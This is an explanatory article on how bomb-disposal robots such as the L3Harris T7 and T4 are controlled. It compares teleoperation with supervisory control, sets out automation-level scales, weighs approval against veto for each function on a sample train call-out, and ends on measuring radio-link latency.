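# Supervisory Control and Operator Override in Bomb-Disposal Robots

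## How bomb-disposal robots are controlled

Explosive ordnance disposal (EOD) is finding, identifying, making safe and removing explosive devices, whether military munitions or improvised bombs. Armed forces and many police forces have specialist EOD teams, which, where possible, send a robot to the device before sending a person. The robot is usually a tracked vehicle with an arm, several cameras and a radio. A technician drives it from a distance while watching its camera feeds on a screen.

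Carpenter (2013), in *The Quiet Professional*, interviewed 23 US military EOD personnel about their everyday work with robots, and gives distance from the explosive as the key reason for using one. Carpenter also reports that team members give the team leader their opinions during a job, and the leader then decides what the group will do. The technician at the controls may therefore be carrying out someone else's decision, which matters to a designer adding an "approve" button to the screen. In war zones, attackers often watch a team at work so they can detonate the device remotely when it will do the most harm. Delay therefore carries its own risk, even when the robot is standing still beside the bomb.

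### A call-out from the operator's side

Suppose a passenger has left a bag on a train and the police have called a bomb-disposal team. The team parks at a distance, unloads the robot and opens the operator control unit, the screen and hand controls through which the operator sees and commands the robot. For the T4, a medium-sized robot from the American company L3Harris, the whole unit fits in a box weighing 16 kg, according to EDR Magazine's *L3Harris unveils T4 new medium-size UGV* (a UGV is an uncrewed ground vehicle).

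The operator first drives the robot up to the carriage. L3Harris also makes a larger robot, the T7, which weighs 322 kg with its arm and batteries. L3Harris' *T7 Multi-Mission Robotic System* lists a top speed of at least 8 km/h and the ability to climb stairs and slopes of more than 45 degrees. The robot carries nine cameras, and much of the operator's skill is knowing which one to look at. Two face forward and back for driving. Four sit at the corners of the body, and Army Technology's *T7 Explosive Ordnance Disposal (EOD) Robot* says these help the operator manoeuvre in tight places.

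The operator then studies the bag before anything touches it, using a mast-mounted camera that pans, tilts and magnifies up to 120 times. Two more cameras, one on the gripper and one halfway along the arm, become most useful when the robot begins to handle objects.

The T7's arm reaches 2.2 m horizontally and lifts at least 113 kg close to the body but only about 27 kg at full stretch, according to its maker's data sheet, L3Harris (2025). The arm follows the movements of the operator's hand on a grip that Mönch, a defence publisher, likens to the back end of a gun. Sensors in the robot's fingers measure how hard they are squeezing and whether they have met an obstacle, and the grip reproduces those forces against the operator's palm, which is called haptic feedback. Together with good cameras, this lets an operator do delicate tasks from a safe distance. The UK Ministry of Defence's *New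 bomb disposal robots for the British Army* (2024) mentions unzipping a bag and opening a car's glove box. The accessories listed in L3Harris (2026) include fingers without haptic sensing and a simpler handheld controller, so whether a particular T7 has haptic feedback depends on how its owner has equipped it.

The operator may next use one of the robot's tools. The important one here is the disruptor, which fires on the operator's command to disable a device. Firing it can't be undone, whereas the operator could have reversed nearly every earlier step by backing the robot out or letting go of the bag. When the job is finished, the operator drives the robot back using the same cameras.

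Control depends on the link between the robot and the control unit. According to EDR Magazine, the T4's radio has a range of 1 km with a clear line of sight and 200 m when obstructed. The shorter range is more useful for planning because the army bought the T4 largely for work inside trains, aircraft and buildings. A team can also use a cable, and Army Technology lists a 275 m fibre-optic spool for the T7. A cable is immune to radio interference, but the robot has to drag it round corners and the operator has to retrieve it. L3Harris also sells a radio repeater. Designers must separately decide what the robot should do by itself when commands stop arriving, known as its lost-link behaviour.

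### The robots in service in 2026

*US Navy, Marines to get L3Harris robots for bomb disposal missions* (Fletcher, 2026) reports that the two services ordered 34 large T7 robots in January 2026 for delivery within the year. L3Harris did not disclose the price. The contract includes training for the robots' operators. L3Harris (2026) advertised the T7's mobility, manipulation and "intuitive control", qualities that matter in a robot driven by a person. The US Air Force had already bought 170 T7s in 2021. In October 2020 it also began delivering 333 medium-sized robots, the Man Transportable Robot System Increment II, to its explosive ordnance disposal units, with three to five planned for each unit. An Air Force release reposted by MilitarySpot (2020) describes this robot as "remotely operated". Joint Base San Antonio, in Texas, reported that it replaced a model that had been in service for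 ten years.

Britain has bought from the same company. It received its 122nd and last T7 in July 2021, according to Defense Advancement's *U.K. MoD Receives Final Explosive Ordnance Disposal Robot* (2021), to replace remote-controlled vehicles in use since 1995. In May 2024 the government announced a £21 million contract for 50 of the smaller T4s. The T4 weighs about 100 kg and can be carried in an ordinary four-by-four, and the Ministry of Defence wanted it for rapid response. *First batch of high-tech robots delivered to UK forces*, published by the ministry's procurement arm, Defence Equipment and Support, puts the whole project at £32 million and lists Army and Royal Navy teams in the UK, Cyprus and Gibraltar as the users. Joint Forces News (2025) reported that by September 2025 the robot had reached initial operating capability, the point at which a force can begin to use new equipment.

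A British defence minister has also told the House of Commons that the Army has acquired new medium-class robots for bomb disposal. UA.News' *British Army acquires robots for bomb disposal*, which reports this second-hand from the UK Defence Journal, does not name the model, but it is probably the T4. According to the article, British Army teams go out on more than 2,500 calls a year within the United Kingdom.

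Bomb-disposal robots do very little unaided, according to their makers and buyers. The T7's data sheet lists two functions in which the arm moves without the operator guiding it. One sends the arm to a preset position, either a standard pose or one the operator has saved. The other, "rewind", reverses the arm's recent motion. In 2013 Carpenter described EOD robots as "semiautonomous teleoperated", which still fits, though they are more teleoperated than semiautonomous.

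Luke Pollard, a British defence minister, told Parliament that the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory had run three further trials of land robots for bomb disposal between February and December 2025, according to a copy of his answer on the website Parallel Parliament, *Bomb Disposal* (2025). In a separate trial at an army base in Essex, soldiers of an EOD regiment used AI tools to locate and identify dozens of replica mines and munitions in data from small drones, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *AI-powered drones to detect explosive threats and protect military personnel*. Pollard said that this project mandates a "human-in-the-loop" approach and that its designers keep the AI functions separate from the control of the aircraft and from EOD munitions, according to Parallel Parliament's *Unmanned Air Systems* (2026). When he gave that answer in April 2026, the ministry had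 no formal programme to buy the system.

### In the loop and on the loop

EOD operators today mostly use teleoperation, in which the robot's motion continuously follows the operator's inputs. The tracks turn while the operator pushes the stick and stop when the operator lets go. The operator sets the goal, plans how to reach it and makes every correction.

In supervisory control, a human sets goals, monitors and intervenes while a computer closes at least some of the control loops, meaning that it measures what the machine is doing, compares this with what the machine should be doing, and corrects the difference without waiting for the human. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who did much to establish the idea, divided the human's part into five roles. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for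 the US Army Research Laboratory, lists them as planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning, usually performed in that order and often in repeated cycles. Using an arm preset involves all five on a small scale. The operator decides where the arm should end up (planning), saves that pose (teaching), selects it and watches the arm move (monitoring), stops the arm if it is about to hit a luggage rack (intervening), and saves a better pose for next time (learning).

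Two more terms classify actions by what happens when the human does nothing. An action is human-in-the-loop if it does not happen until a human commands or approves it, and human-on-the-loop if it goes ahead unless a human who is watching stops or changes it. These labels apply to individual actions. Calling a whole machine "a human-in-the-loop robot", as people often do, is a mistake, or at least a shorthand that hides what a designer needs to know, which is which actions wait for a human and which go ahead unless stopped.

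Suppose the gripper has to move from its folded position to a point just above the handle of a bag. Under teleoperation, the operator steers it there manually. Under assisted planning, software works out the path and displays a preview of the motion, and the arm stays still until the operator presses a button to approve it. Starting the movement is then a human-in-the-loop action. If the system instead displays the same motion and starts it after five seconds unless the operator presses "cancel", starting the movement is a human-on-the-loop action.

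With an approval button, the operator approves the start of a movement, and the arm then continues unless the operator halts it. The operator is therefore in the loop for the start of the movement and on the loop for the rest. Suppose the movement covers 80 cm in ten seconds (all numbers in this example are illustrative). If the gripper catches a strap and the arm moves for another second before stopping, it pulls the strap 8 cm. A designer can instead make the arm move only while the operator holds the button down, so that continuing the movement also requires a human command. At the end of the path, the operator may close the gripper by hand and, if necessary, fire the disruptor with a separate deliberate command, which puts the operator back in the loop.

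A specification should therefore attach the label to an action and state where that action begins and ends. For example, "The operator approves all arm movements" does not specify whether one approval covers two seconds of travel or ten, or whether it still applies if the bag has shifted since the preview.

The default also determines what happens when the operator is inattentive or absent. If the operator turns to speak to the team leader, an arm that needs approval stays still, while an arm that moves unless vetoed starts moving. A broken communications link has much the same effect. Approval can't get through, which causes a delay, but neither can a veto, so an arm that moves unless vetoed will go ahead unless the designer has provided for this. Requiring approval is the more cautious default for most actions near a bomb, but a robot slipping backwards down a staircase should be able to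 brake without waiting for approval.

### Two scales of automation

In 1978, Sheridan and William Verplank proposed the best-known scale for how a human and a computer divide control, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely operated underwater machines. It has ten levels, from a human who does everything to a computer that does everything and need not tell the human. Chen and colleagues print a later version, modified from a paper that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 the human has a limited time to veto the action before it happens automatically. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the human as necessary. Above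 that it tells the human less and less, and at level 10 it ignores the human altogether.

The boundary between in-the-loop and on-the-loop control falls between levels 5 and 6. Level 7 is harder to place because its classification depends on how long the action lasts. An operator who is told of an action just after it has begun can still halt most of a ten-second arm movement, but cannot stop a shot.

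A single level of automation also does not show which parts of the job the computer is doing. Parasuraman and colleagues separated four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action and carrying the action out. This distinction is useful for describing the British drone project, where the computer does much of the analysis but none of the deciding, so no single level describes both stages.

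Mica Endsley and David Kaber built the division of labour into their scale from the outset. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload in a dynamic control task* (1999), they took four functions and asked of each whether the human (H), the computer (C) or both (H+C) performed it. The functions are monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. They arrived at ten levels:

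| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Carrying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | H | H | H | H |
| 2. Action support | H+C | H | H | H+C |
| 3. Batch processing | H+C | H | H | C |
| 4. Shared control | H+C | H+C | H | H+C |
| 5. Decision support | H+C | H+C | H | C |
| 6. Blended decision making | H+C | H+C | H+C | C |
| 7. Rigid system | H+C | C | H | C |
| 8. Automated decision making | H+C | H+C | C | C |
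| 9. Supervisory control | H+C | C | C | C |
| 10. Full automation | C | C | C | C |

Today's EOD robots are near the top of this table. An arm that copies the operator's hand movements is at level 2, because the operator chooses every motion and the machine helps execute it. A preset is at level 3, because the operator picks the pose and the computer drives the joints. Assisted planning is closest to level 6, where the computer suggests a choice and carries it out if the human consents, though the human can still choose something else.

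The term "supervisory control" has two meanings. Sheridan uses it for a broad family of control methods that includes the arm preset. Endsley and Kaber use it only for level 9, at which the computer generates the options, selects among them and acts, while the human watches and steps in if necessary. The preset is therefore supervisory control in Sheridan's sense but six levels below it on Endsley and Kaber's scale. A reader who meets the sentence "supervisory control reduced workload" has to find out which sense the writer intended before drawing any conclusion about a robot. From here on, the term has Sheridan's broad sense unless the text specifies the Endsley and Kaber level.

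### Stop, veto and takeover

An override is any operator action that stops, vetoes or replaces what the robot is doing. Engineers and officials tend to use the word for all three, although the three place quite different demands on the operator and the machine.

A stop halts an action that has already begun. The operator only needs to see that something is wrong, and need not know the cause or what to do next. The robot must halt promptly and then hold a safe state, meaning one that adds no danger. Which state is safe depends on what the robot is doing. Freezing the arm in mid-air is probably safe if it is holding nothing. It may not be safe if the arm is holding a heavy object at full stretch while the robot stands on a slope, and cutting power to the motors could be even worse if the joints then sag.

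A veto cancels an action before it begins. It works only if the designer has built in a delay between the robot announcing an action and starting it, and the delay must be long enough for the operator to respond. If the delay is five seconds, for example, the operator has to notice the message, understand what the robot is about to do, compare this with what the cameras show and press the button, and the signal has to reach the robot, all within that time. A veto that arrives in time is the cleanest of the three overrides because the robot has not moved and there is nothing to undo.

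In a takeover, the operator overrides the robot and then controls it by hand. This is the most demanding kind of override because the operator must recognize that the arm is going wrong and also know where it is, what it is touching, which camera shows it best and which way it will move when the control grip moves. The operator may have only a few seconds after a surprise to work this out. The T7's rewind function is a more limited intervention. After stopping the arm, the operator can send it back along the path it took. This is sensible if the path is still clear, but less so if the gripper has since closed on a strap.

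These distinctions hardly matter under pure teleoperation. The operator stops the robot by releasing the controls, has no announced action to veto, and has nothing to take over because the robot is already under manual control. The distinctions begin to matter once any function runs by itself, even a simple preset, because the arm can then move while the operator's hands are off the controls.

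## Deciding which actions need approval

Once a robot can do even one thing by itself, its designer has to decide who starts each action. The designer first divides the mission into functions small enough that one answer suits the whole function. "Approach the bag" is too coarse because it includes crossing a car park, climbing into a carriage and unfolding the arm beside a seat, which carry quite different risks.

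Each function then gets one of four authorities: human commands, human approves, human may veto, or robot acts alone. The operator is in the loop when commanding or approving. A commanding operator chooses the action, while an approving operator accepts or rejects the robot's choice. A veto puts the operator on the loop. Letting the robot act alone gives the operator no useful chance to object, but it suits a few actions, such as braking on a slope.

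Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide automation into four stages and argue that a designer can automate each to a different degree. When a robot lifts a bag by its handle, for example, cameras and a laser scanner first acquire the information. Software then analyses it to find the handle and work out how far away it is. Next, the operator or the computer decides how to approach, and finally the motors act. A designer might let the computer carry out the first two stages and propose an approach in the third, but require the operator's approval before the fourth.

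The first two stages can lead to harm even though nothing moves during them. A false alarm usually wastes only time, but a miss is worse because a robot or a person may enter ground that software has wrongly marked as clear. Analysis therefore needs the same scrutiny as movement, and that scrutiny should cover the consequences of what people do with the results.

### Four tests for each function

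Parasuraman and colleagues judge automation first by its effect on the human operator's mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill loss. Their secondary criteria include the automation's reliability and the consequences of its decisions and actions. For a bomb-disposal robot, the secondary criteria should come first, because a light workload doesn't make up for the arm hitting the device. A designer can apply them to each action by asking whether the operator can undo it, how quickly it can do harm, whether the operator can see it going wrong, and how reliable the automation is at the kind of site where the robot will work.

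Operators give approval before an action starts, but they often veto one after it has begun, so the choice depends on how much a late correction can still fix. If the robot takes a wrong turn in a car park, the operator can stop it and drive it back, so a veto is enough. A shot from the disruptor can't be undone, so it needs approval. Many actions near a device look reversible but are not. An arm that has nudged a bag can return to where it started, but the bag has still moved, and a device that reacts to movement may have reacted.

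Speed of harm matters because a veto works only if the operator can stop the robot before the harm occurs. Suppose the operator needs 2 seconds to notice a problem and press stop, the command takes 0.5 seconds to arrive, and the robot takes another second to halt, for a total of 3.5 seconds (all numbers in this example are illustrative). If the operator can first recognise an obstacle when it is 3 m away, a veto works only below 3 ÷ 3.5 = 0.86 m/s, or about 3 km/h. At the T7's top speed of 8 km/h, the robot would cover the 3 m in less than 1.4 seconds. A rule that permits driving under veto is therefore incomplete without a speed limit.

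The same calculation shows why arms usually need approval. If the gripper may pass within 5 cm of a bag, the arm could move no faster than 1.4 cm/s for a veto to work, and a 50 cm movement would take 35 seconds. Checking a preview and then moving at normal speed may well be quicker.

*MIL-STD-882E* (Smith, 2012), the US military's standard for system safety, uses a similar comparison to categorise software that controls potentially dangerous hardware. Category 1, "autonomous", applies if nothing can detect a fault and safely intervene before an accident. Category 2, "semi-autonomous", applies if independent safety mechanisms have time to do so. Category 3 includes software whose commands a human or another controller must complete, with redundant protection against each hazard. Engineers combine the category with the severity of the possible accident to decide how thoroughly to analyse and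 test the software. A veto that arrives too late does not keep a function out of category 1, regardless of the on-screen label. The current edition is the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023).

A veto also does not help if the operator cannot see the fault. When the gripper passes behind a seat, for example, the camera shows the arm but not what the gripper is touching. Poor visibility is a reason to require approval, because the operator can at least check the plan against the robot's existing pictures before the arm moves. If the plan is itself based on those poor pictures, the operator should instead command the arm in small steps. Adding another camera may work better than either approach.

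Low reliability is another reason to require approval. Suppose 5 out of 100 proposed arm paths are wrong. The operator has to catch the same five with either approval or a veto, but with approval the arm is still stationary. If only one path in several thousand is wrong, the operator may start pressing "approve" out of habit, and the check adds delay while catching few errors. A veto then makes more sense, provided the action passes the other tests. Reliability has to be measured with similar ground, lighting and objects, because success in an empty corridor is weak evidence of success in a crowded carriage.

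A designer should not average the four results. Even if a firing mechanism works every time, the decision to fire still belongs to a human because firing cannot be reversed. The tests can also rule out human involvement, as they do when a robot is slipping down a staircase.

### How the semi-autonomous functions work

Carnegie Mellon University's National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC) built a "click and go" driving function with US Navy funding. According to NREC's *EOD Robot Operator Assist*, the operator selects a destination on a touch-screen and software plans a route. The robot then drives along the route without needing approval for each movement, using a laser scanner to detect obstacles, while the operator supervises and can take control.

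NREC also added a ring of small cameras that see all around the robot, and a pan-tilt-zoom camera with a laser range finder. These cameras matter as much to the operator's veto as the route planner does, because an operator with only a forward view cannot stop the robot's rear corner from hitting something.

Arms took longer to automate, and in 2008 the operators of EOD robots in service still had to control every arm movement themselves. *Low-cost semi-autonomous manipulation technique for explosive ordnance disposal robots* (Czop, Del Signore and Hacker, 2008) describes the Autonomous Robotic Manipulator, the US Navy's low-cost attempt to change this. An operator could click on a point for the arm to reach, or tell the arm to move a set distance or turn to a set angle. The operator could also save arm positions and record macros, which are sequences of positions that the arm repeats on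 request. The Navy team expected these features to reduce the operator's time on target. Saved positions, at least, are now in service on the T7.

The operator starts each of these movements, but a macro runs several of them from one command. A macro that stores only joint positions also repeats the arm's old shape wherever the bag now is. If the robot has rolled 10 cm forward since the operator recorded the macro, the gripper will finish 10 cm further forward too. A single command is reasonable for folding the arm away in clear space, but a macro that reaches into a bag should stop for approval before each movement.

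Later Navy work let the operator select an object on ordinary video. A click on a flat picture gives a direction but not a distance, so the object lies somewhere on the line P = C + s·d, where C is the camera's position, d is the direction through the chosen pixel and s is the unknown distance. Mobility Engineering's *A Modular Approach to Video Designation of Manipulation Targets for Mobile Manipulators* lists ten steps for finding s and moving the arm.

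The computer first roughly estimates the object's position using the line from the camera, the location of the ground and the arm's reach. It points a laser scanner there and tilts it up and down to collect a cloud of measured points. Software sorts the points into a three-dimensional grid of cubes, then follows the line until it meets something solid, which gives the true distance. Finally, the computer uses inverse kinematics to calculate the joint angles that would put the gripper where it should be, and commands the motors to those angles.

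The Navy required the arm to go to the object without grasping it, so the operator still decides whether to make contact. But the ten steps include no pause between calculating the angles and moving the motors. If the operator clicks a few pixels to one side of a thin strap, the line may continue to the wall behind it, and the operator won't see the mistake until the arm moves to the wrong place. A designer could have the system display the calculated pose over the video and wait for a button press, which would turn the method into assisted planning.

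The size of each command also matters. In the early 2010s Jorgen Pedersen, the head of the robotics company RE2, told Army Technology that operators would eventually be able to order a robot to open a door. He expected smaller orders sooner, such as aligning the gripper with the door knob and then moving towards it. Splitting a task into smaller orders takes longer, but it lets the operator check the result of each order before giving the next.

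Dividing control between operator and robot is harder when the robot has two arms, because no operator can comfortably control every joint. *Recent Enhancements to Mobile Bimanual Robotic Teleoperation* (Tunstel, Wolfe and colleagues, 2013) describes three kinds of control and two prototypes at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, with 29 to 42 independent joints depending on the version. In direct control, the operator commands each joint, for instance by wearing motion trackers and gloves so that the robot copies the operator's movements. In reduced-order control, the operator commands fewer quantities and software works out the rest. In supervised autonomy, the operator gives high-level commands and the robot carries them out.

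Reduced-order control relies on the robot having more joints than the task needs. Specifying where two hands are takes 12 numbers, three for the position and three for the orientation of each. The torso has 3 joints and each arm has 7, for a total of 17, so the joints can move in at least 17 − 12 = 5 independent ways without shifting either hand, as long as no joint is at its limit. APL's software uses this freedom to steady the cameras, keep joints away from their limits and reduce the load on the motors.

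The operator commands the hands, while the robot moves its torso on its own. That is fine in open space, but inside a train an elbow could hit a seat while both hands stay where the operator is looking. The torso's movements may therefore need their own limits or the operator's approval.

A more basic problem with the APL prototypes was that slack in the gears, together with sensor and motor-control errors, made the robot's estimate of its joint positions drift from the true positions. Tunstel and colleagues say an experienced operator may be able to compensate with extra effort. But an automatic function that keeps the arm out of a forbidden area relies only on the estimate, so it can fail the reliability test even if its software contains no mistakes.

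### Soldiers choosing their own modes

The Idaho National Laboratory gave soldiers several of these options and recorded which ones they used. Walker and Gertman (2010), in *CMMAD Usability Case Study in Support of Countermine and Hazard Sensing*, report two weeks of trials at a US Army test site. Five soldiers and one expert in unexploded ordnance searched for landmines and for hidden metal or explosives, but did not have to disarm anything. Four of the six had at least a year's combat experience in Iraq, and all six received less than 45 minutes of training.

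The laboratory put its own control software on two small tracked robots, a PackBot and a Talon, along with laser scanners and an arm for carrying sensors. The software offered a range of modes:

- In teleoperation, the operator drove without help.
- In safe mode, the operator drove while the software slowed the robot near obstacles and blocked movements that could cause a collision.
- In target mode, the operator dropped a marker on a map, and the robot planned a route and drove there.
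- In autonomous mode, the operator set a whole task, such as sweeping an area for mines.

In the first two scenarios, all six participants inspected targets on an obstacle course of about 35 m by 10 m, first for metal and then for explosives. In the third, five participants searched three possible hiding places and could switch freely between target mode and safe mode. In the fourth, three participants explored a concrete culvert, and in the fifth, three looked for inert mines in a field. In some runs a tarpaulin hid the course, so the operator had to rely on the screen.

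The most useful result comes from the third scenario, where participants could choose the mode. Four of the five preferred to drive in safe mode while searching, even between hiding places. For the return trip, four of the five used target mode, dropping a marker and letting the robot drive back by itself. The fifth had forgotten about target mode and later wished he had used it. Most participants in the minefield also preferred target mode, since the software could detect and classify the mines and several of them saw no need to be constantly involved.

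These choices fit the four tests fairly well. The return journey crossed ground the robot had already mapped, and a wrong turn would have done little harm. Searching required the operator to interpret readings and decide where to put the sensor next. The joystick records also fit, since participants pushed the stick to its limit when driving but moved the arm in small increments. One participant asked for slower sideways arm movement because the existing speed could be dangerous near an explosive.

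In the minefield, the Talon had no camera, and its low-mounted laser scanner recorded blades of grass as obstacles. One participant would not have run the robot without a camera. The same mapping software had worked well indoors, so a designer could reasonably let the robot drive itself, subject to the operator's veto, in a corridor but not in long grass.

Participants rated their overall workload at about 3 on a ten-point version of NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that measures perceived workload. The choice of mode made no significant difference in the first two scenarios. Walker and Gertman suggest that the whole system may have reduced workload so much that the modes hardly mattered, but the trial included no conventional robot for comparison. The laboratory was also testing its own software, and had very few participants. All of them said they trusted the system, but an operator who trusts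 a robot completely may not watch it closely enough to use a veto.

### Trials since 2025

Recent British work on AI for bomb disposal has concentrated on acquiring and analysing information. *Drones using AI to spot explosive dangers and help keep soldiers safe*, from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), reports that Dstl showed in the Essex drone trial that it could rapidly retrain the AI models for new threats and environments. This is valuable, but an accuracy figure may be out of date after each retraining, so the team should measure accuracy again before relying on the figure. Software can safely mark a suspicious object without permission, but a human should decide whether ground is clear.

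In another trial, reported in April 2026, Dstl sent robots into an empty shop to sample and clean up simulated chemical, biological or radiological contamination. Some of the skills overlap with those needed for bomb disposal. The robots included vehicles that can climb stairs, open car doors and use tools. They operate autonomously, but a person can switch them to remote control if necessary. Dstl gives no results for the switching, which an EOD designer would particularly want to see.

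The Czech army tried more than 30 ground-robot systems at an exercise in September 2026, with engineering and bomb disposal among the possible uses. Centrum.cz's *Roboti ve službách armády* (2026) quotes Captain Králiček as saying that the aim of autonomy was to reduce manual work, not to remove people from decisions. Lieutenant Colonel Vít Knapek said the army needed to know under what conditions a robot had crossed an obstacle and whether it could do so again, because one success was not enough. UA.News reports that Britain has also tried remote technologies on realistic disposal tasks, but does not say how much the robots did by themselves.

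There is less research on changing the autonomy of a robot's tracks and arm together. *A Mini-Review on Mobile Manipulators with Variable Autonomy* (Contreras, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2024) examined 38 papers and found that researchers usually varied the autonomy of only one. For now, it is sensible to finish driving before starting an arm movement, and to set separately how much each may do without approval.

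### One mission, divided

The table below applies the tests to the suspicious bag on the train. The robot in this example has click-and-go driving and assisted planning for the arm, and the distances are illustrative.

| Function | Authority | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mark possible suspicious objects on the video | Robot acts alone | A false alarm costs little, and the operator still searches the whole picture |
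| Drive along the empty platform | Human may veto | The robot is slow, visible and easy to drive back |
| Climb into the carriage | Human approves the route and holds a button during the climb | A fall could damage the robot and block the doorway |
| Brake if the tracks slip | Robot acts alone | The operator would react too late |
| Drive the last 3 m to the bag | Human commands | Hitting the bag could set off the device |
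| Move the arm to 10 cm above the bag | Human approves the plan and holds a button during the movement | The arm can do harm quickly, and the operator may not see all of it |
| Touch, open or grip the bag | Human commands | Contact may be irreversible |
| Aim the disruptor | Human commands | The right aim depends on what the operator thinks is in the bag |
| Fire the disruptor | Human gives a separate, deliberate command | Nobody can undo the shot |
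| Withdraw the empty arm | Human approves the plan | The earlier path may no longer be clear |
| Drive back with nothing in the gripper | Human may veto | The robot has already mapped the route |

The robot should stop at 3 m, where control passes from the software to the operator, and wait for the operator to start driving by hand. If it handed over control while still moving, the operator might believe the software was steering when nobody was. Approval of an arm plan should cover only one path and lapse if the robot or the bag moves, or if the operator waits so long that the preview may be out of date.

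Firing stays outside the approval system. The software should not offer a "fire" option for the operator to accept, because accepting a suggestion takes less thought than deciding to fire. The command should also have its own firing circuit.

Some experimental evidence supports keeping this decision with a human. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) compared manual control, full automation and a divided scheme in which the computer found and identified the target while a pilot controlled weapon release. Participants responded faster to a monitoring task under the divided scheme than under full automation. Tracking errors were largest under manual control, so the computer's help was useful. However, this was a flying task, and the result concerns attention more than the quality of decisions to fire. A better reason to require human approval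 for the disruptor is that firing it cannot be undone.

### The case against this division

Approvals prolong the job, which increases the danger to everyone near the bomb. For example, if a job needs 15 arm movements and the operator spends 6 seconds checking each preview, approvals add 90 seconds. Replacing each approval with a five-second veto period would save only 15 of those seconds. Letting one approval cover several movements would save more, but the operator would be approving later movements before seeing the results of earlier ones.

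Approval does not guarantee that anyone has checked the plan properly. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents while responding to air traffic control instructions. Each descent contained a conflict, either because the instruction had incompatible goals or because the automation carried it out inappropriately. The pilots often failed to notice the conflict and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. Among the conflicts caused by the automation, they were most likely to miss those in which it did more than they expected.

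The preview of an arm movement should show everything that will move, including the elbow and torso, not just the gripper's destination. Approval gives the operator a chance to catch an error, but it is not a complete safeguard because an operator in a hurry may still miss something.

*Automation management strategies* surveyed 206 airline pilots and found that most favoured giving consent over having a veto or full automation, chiefly because it kept them in control. Their preference shifted towards a veto when workload was high, time was short or the task was less critical. An EOD operator may want the same flexibility, but time pressure also makes a bad plan harder to spot, so the operator's preference should not override the tests for actions close to the device.

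Relying on a veto also requires the operator to decide when to intervene. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods studied a proposed air traffic system in which aircraft would choose more of their own paths and controllers would step in only when necessary. Controllers who intervene early may have little evidence that anything is wrong, but if they wait for evidence, they may have too little time left to solve the problem. An operator watching a robot drive towards a doorway at a slightly odd angle faces the same choice. Early intervention is easier to justify when the robot is moving slowly and stopping it does little harm, which is another reason to limit vetoes to places where a stop does little harm.

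The table is based on models of human information processing. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with David Kaber, who helped devise the ten-level scale in the previous section, that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Dividing a mission into neat functions could therefore make a designer overconfident, because a real team may do two functions at once or abandon the planned order when something unexpected appears. The table is best treated as a first proposal for EOD operators to try and criticise.

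The most serious risk of sharing control between the operator and the robot is mode confusion, in which the operator believes the robot is in one mode when it is in another. Suppose an operator nudges the stick during a click-and-go drive. In one design, the nudge cancels the route, and the robot stops when the operator lets go. In another, the nudge only adjusts the steering, and the robot then continues towards the bag. An operator who expects the first design but has the second will let go of the stick to stop the robot, and it will keep driving. This mistake cannot happen under pure teleoperation.

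In the Idaho minefield tests, mental workload in target mode was almost half that in safe mode, although the robot swept for mines and classified them by itself in both. In safe mode, participants had to work out when the robot had finished a sweep and was ready for another command, whereas in target mode they could watch and intervene if necessary. For the three participants, alternating with the robot in short turns was more demanding than handing over a longer stretch of work. They asked for clearer signs that the robot was acting autonomously, which the laboratory later added.

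*Automation* (2003), part of the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on designing for human users, says an automated system should keep its user informed of its mode, intent, function and output. A label reading "AUTO" gives only the mode, while "Driving to marker, 12 m remaining, stick cancels route" also tells the operator what the robot is about to do and how to stop it. The stick should have the same effect in every driving mode, and letting go should always stop the robot.

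## Allowing for delay in the link

When an operator presses stop, the picture on the screen is already slightly old, and the robot receives the command a little later still. Latency is the time from an operator's input to the moment its effect appears on the operator's screen. If the operator pushes the stick and sees the robot start to move 0.4 seconds later, the latency is 400 milliseconds (ms). That includes the time for the command to reach the robot and for the picture to come back, but many published figures cover only one of the two.

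### Where the delay arises

When the operator pushes the stick, the control unit reads its position, converts it to a command and passes the command to the radio. The radio may have to wait for a clear channel or send the command twice. The robot's computer then works out what each motor should do, and the motors take a moment to get the heavy machine moving. A camera captures a frame, a video coder compresses it, the radio sends it back, and the control unit decompresses and displays it.

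Distance adds almost no delay in bomb disposal. A radio signal crosses 1 km in about three millionths of a second, so nearly all the latency comes from the equipment that handles the signal. Parking closer to the robot reduces the delay only if it strengthens the signal.

*A Novel Latency Composition Analysis for Telerobotic Performance Insights* (2024) gives times for several of these stages on a laboratory robot in Nebraska. Calculating the arm's joint angles took about 4 ms. The webcam took about 100 ms to deliver a picture with no network in between. The round trip for commands averaged 6.6 ms over a wired network, 58 ms over Wi-Fi, 115 ms over a mobile phone network and 241 ms from Finland. Every test except the wired one also used a virtual private network, which adds its own delay, so the increase from wired to Wi-Fi is not due to Wi-Fi alone.

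On the wired network, the camera caused far more delay than the commands did, and a faster link would have barely reduced the total. The figures leave out the time the arm took to move, which could be long for a large EOD arm.

### Measuring it end to end

The Nebraska team measured video delay by pointing the robot's camera at a precise timer on a computer screen and showing the video beside the timer. They took 100 screenshots for each network, and the difference between the two readings in each screenshot was the delay. An EOD team could do the same by parking the robot in front of its control unit.

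This method leaves out the time the command takes to reach the robot. A tester can measure the total latency by filming the operator's hand and screen together with a high-speed camera, then counting the frames between the stick moving and the robot responding on the screen. At 240 frames per second, a gap of 96 frames means a latency of 0.4 seconds.

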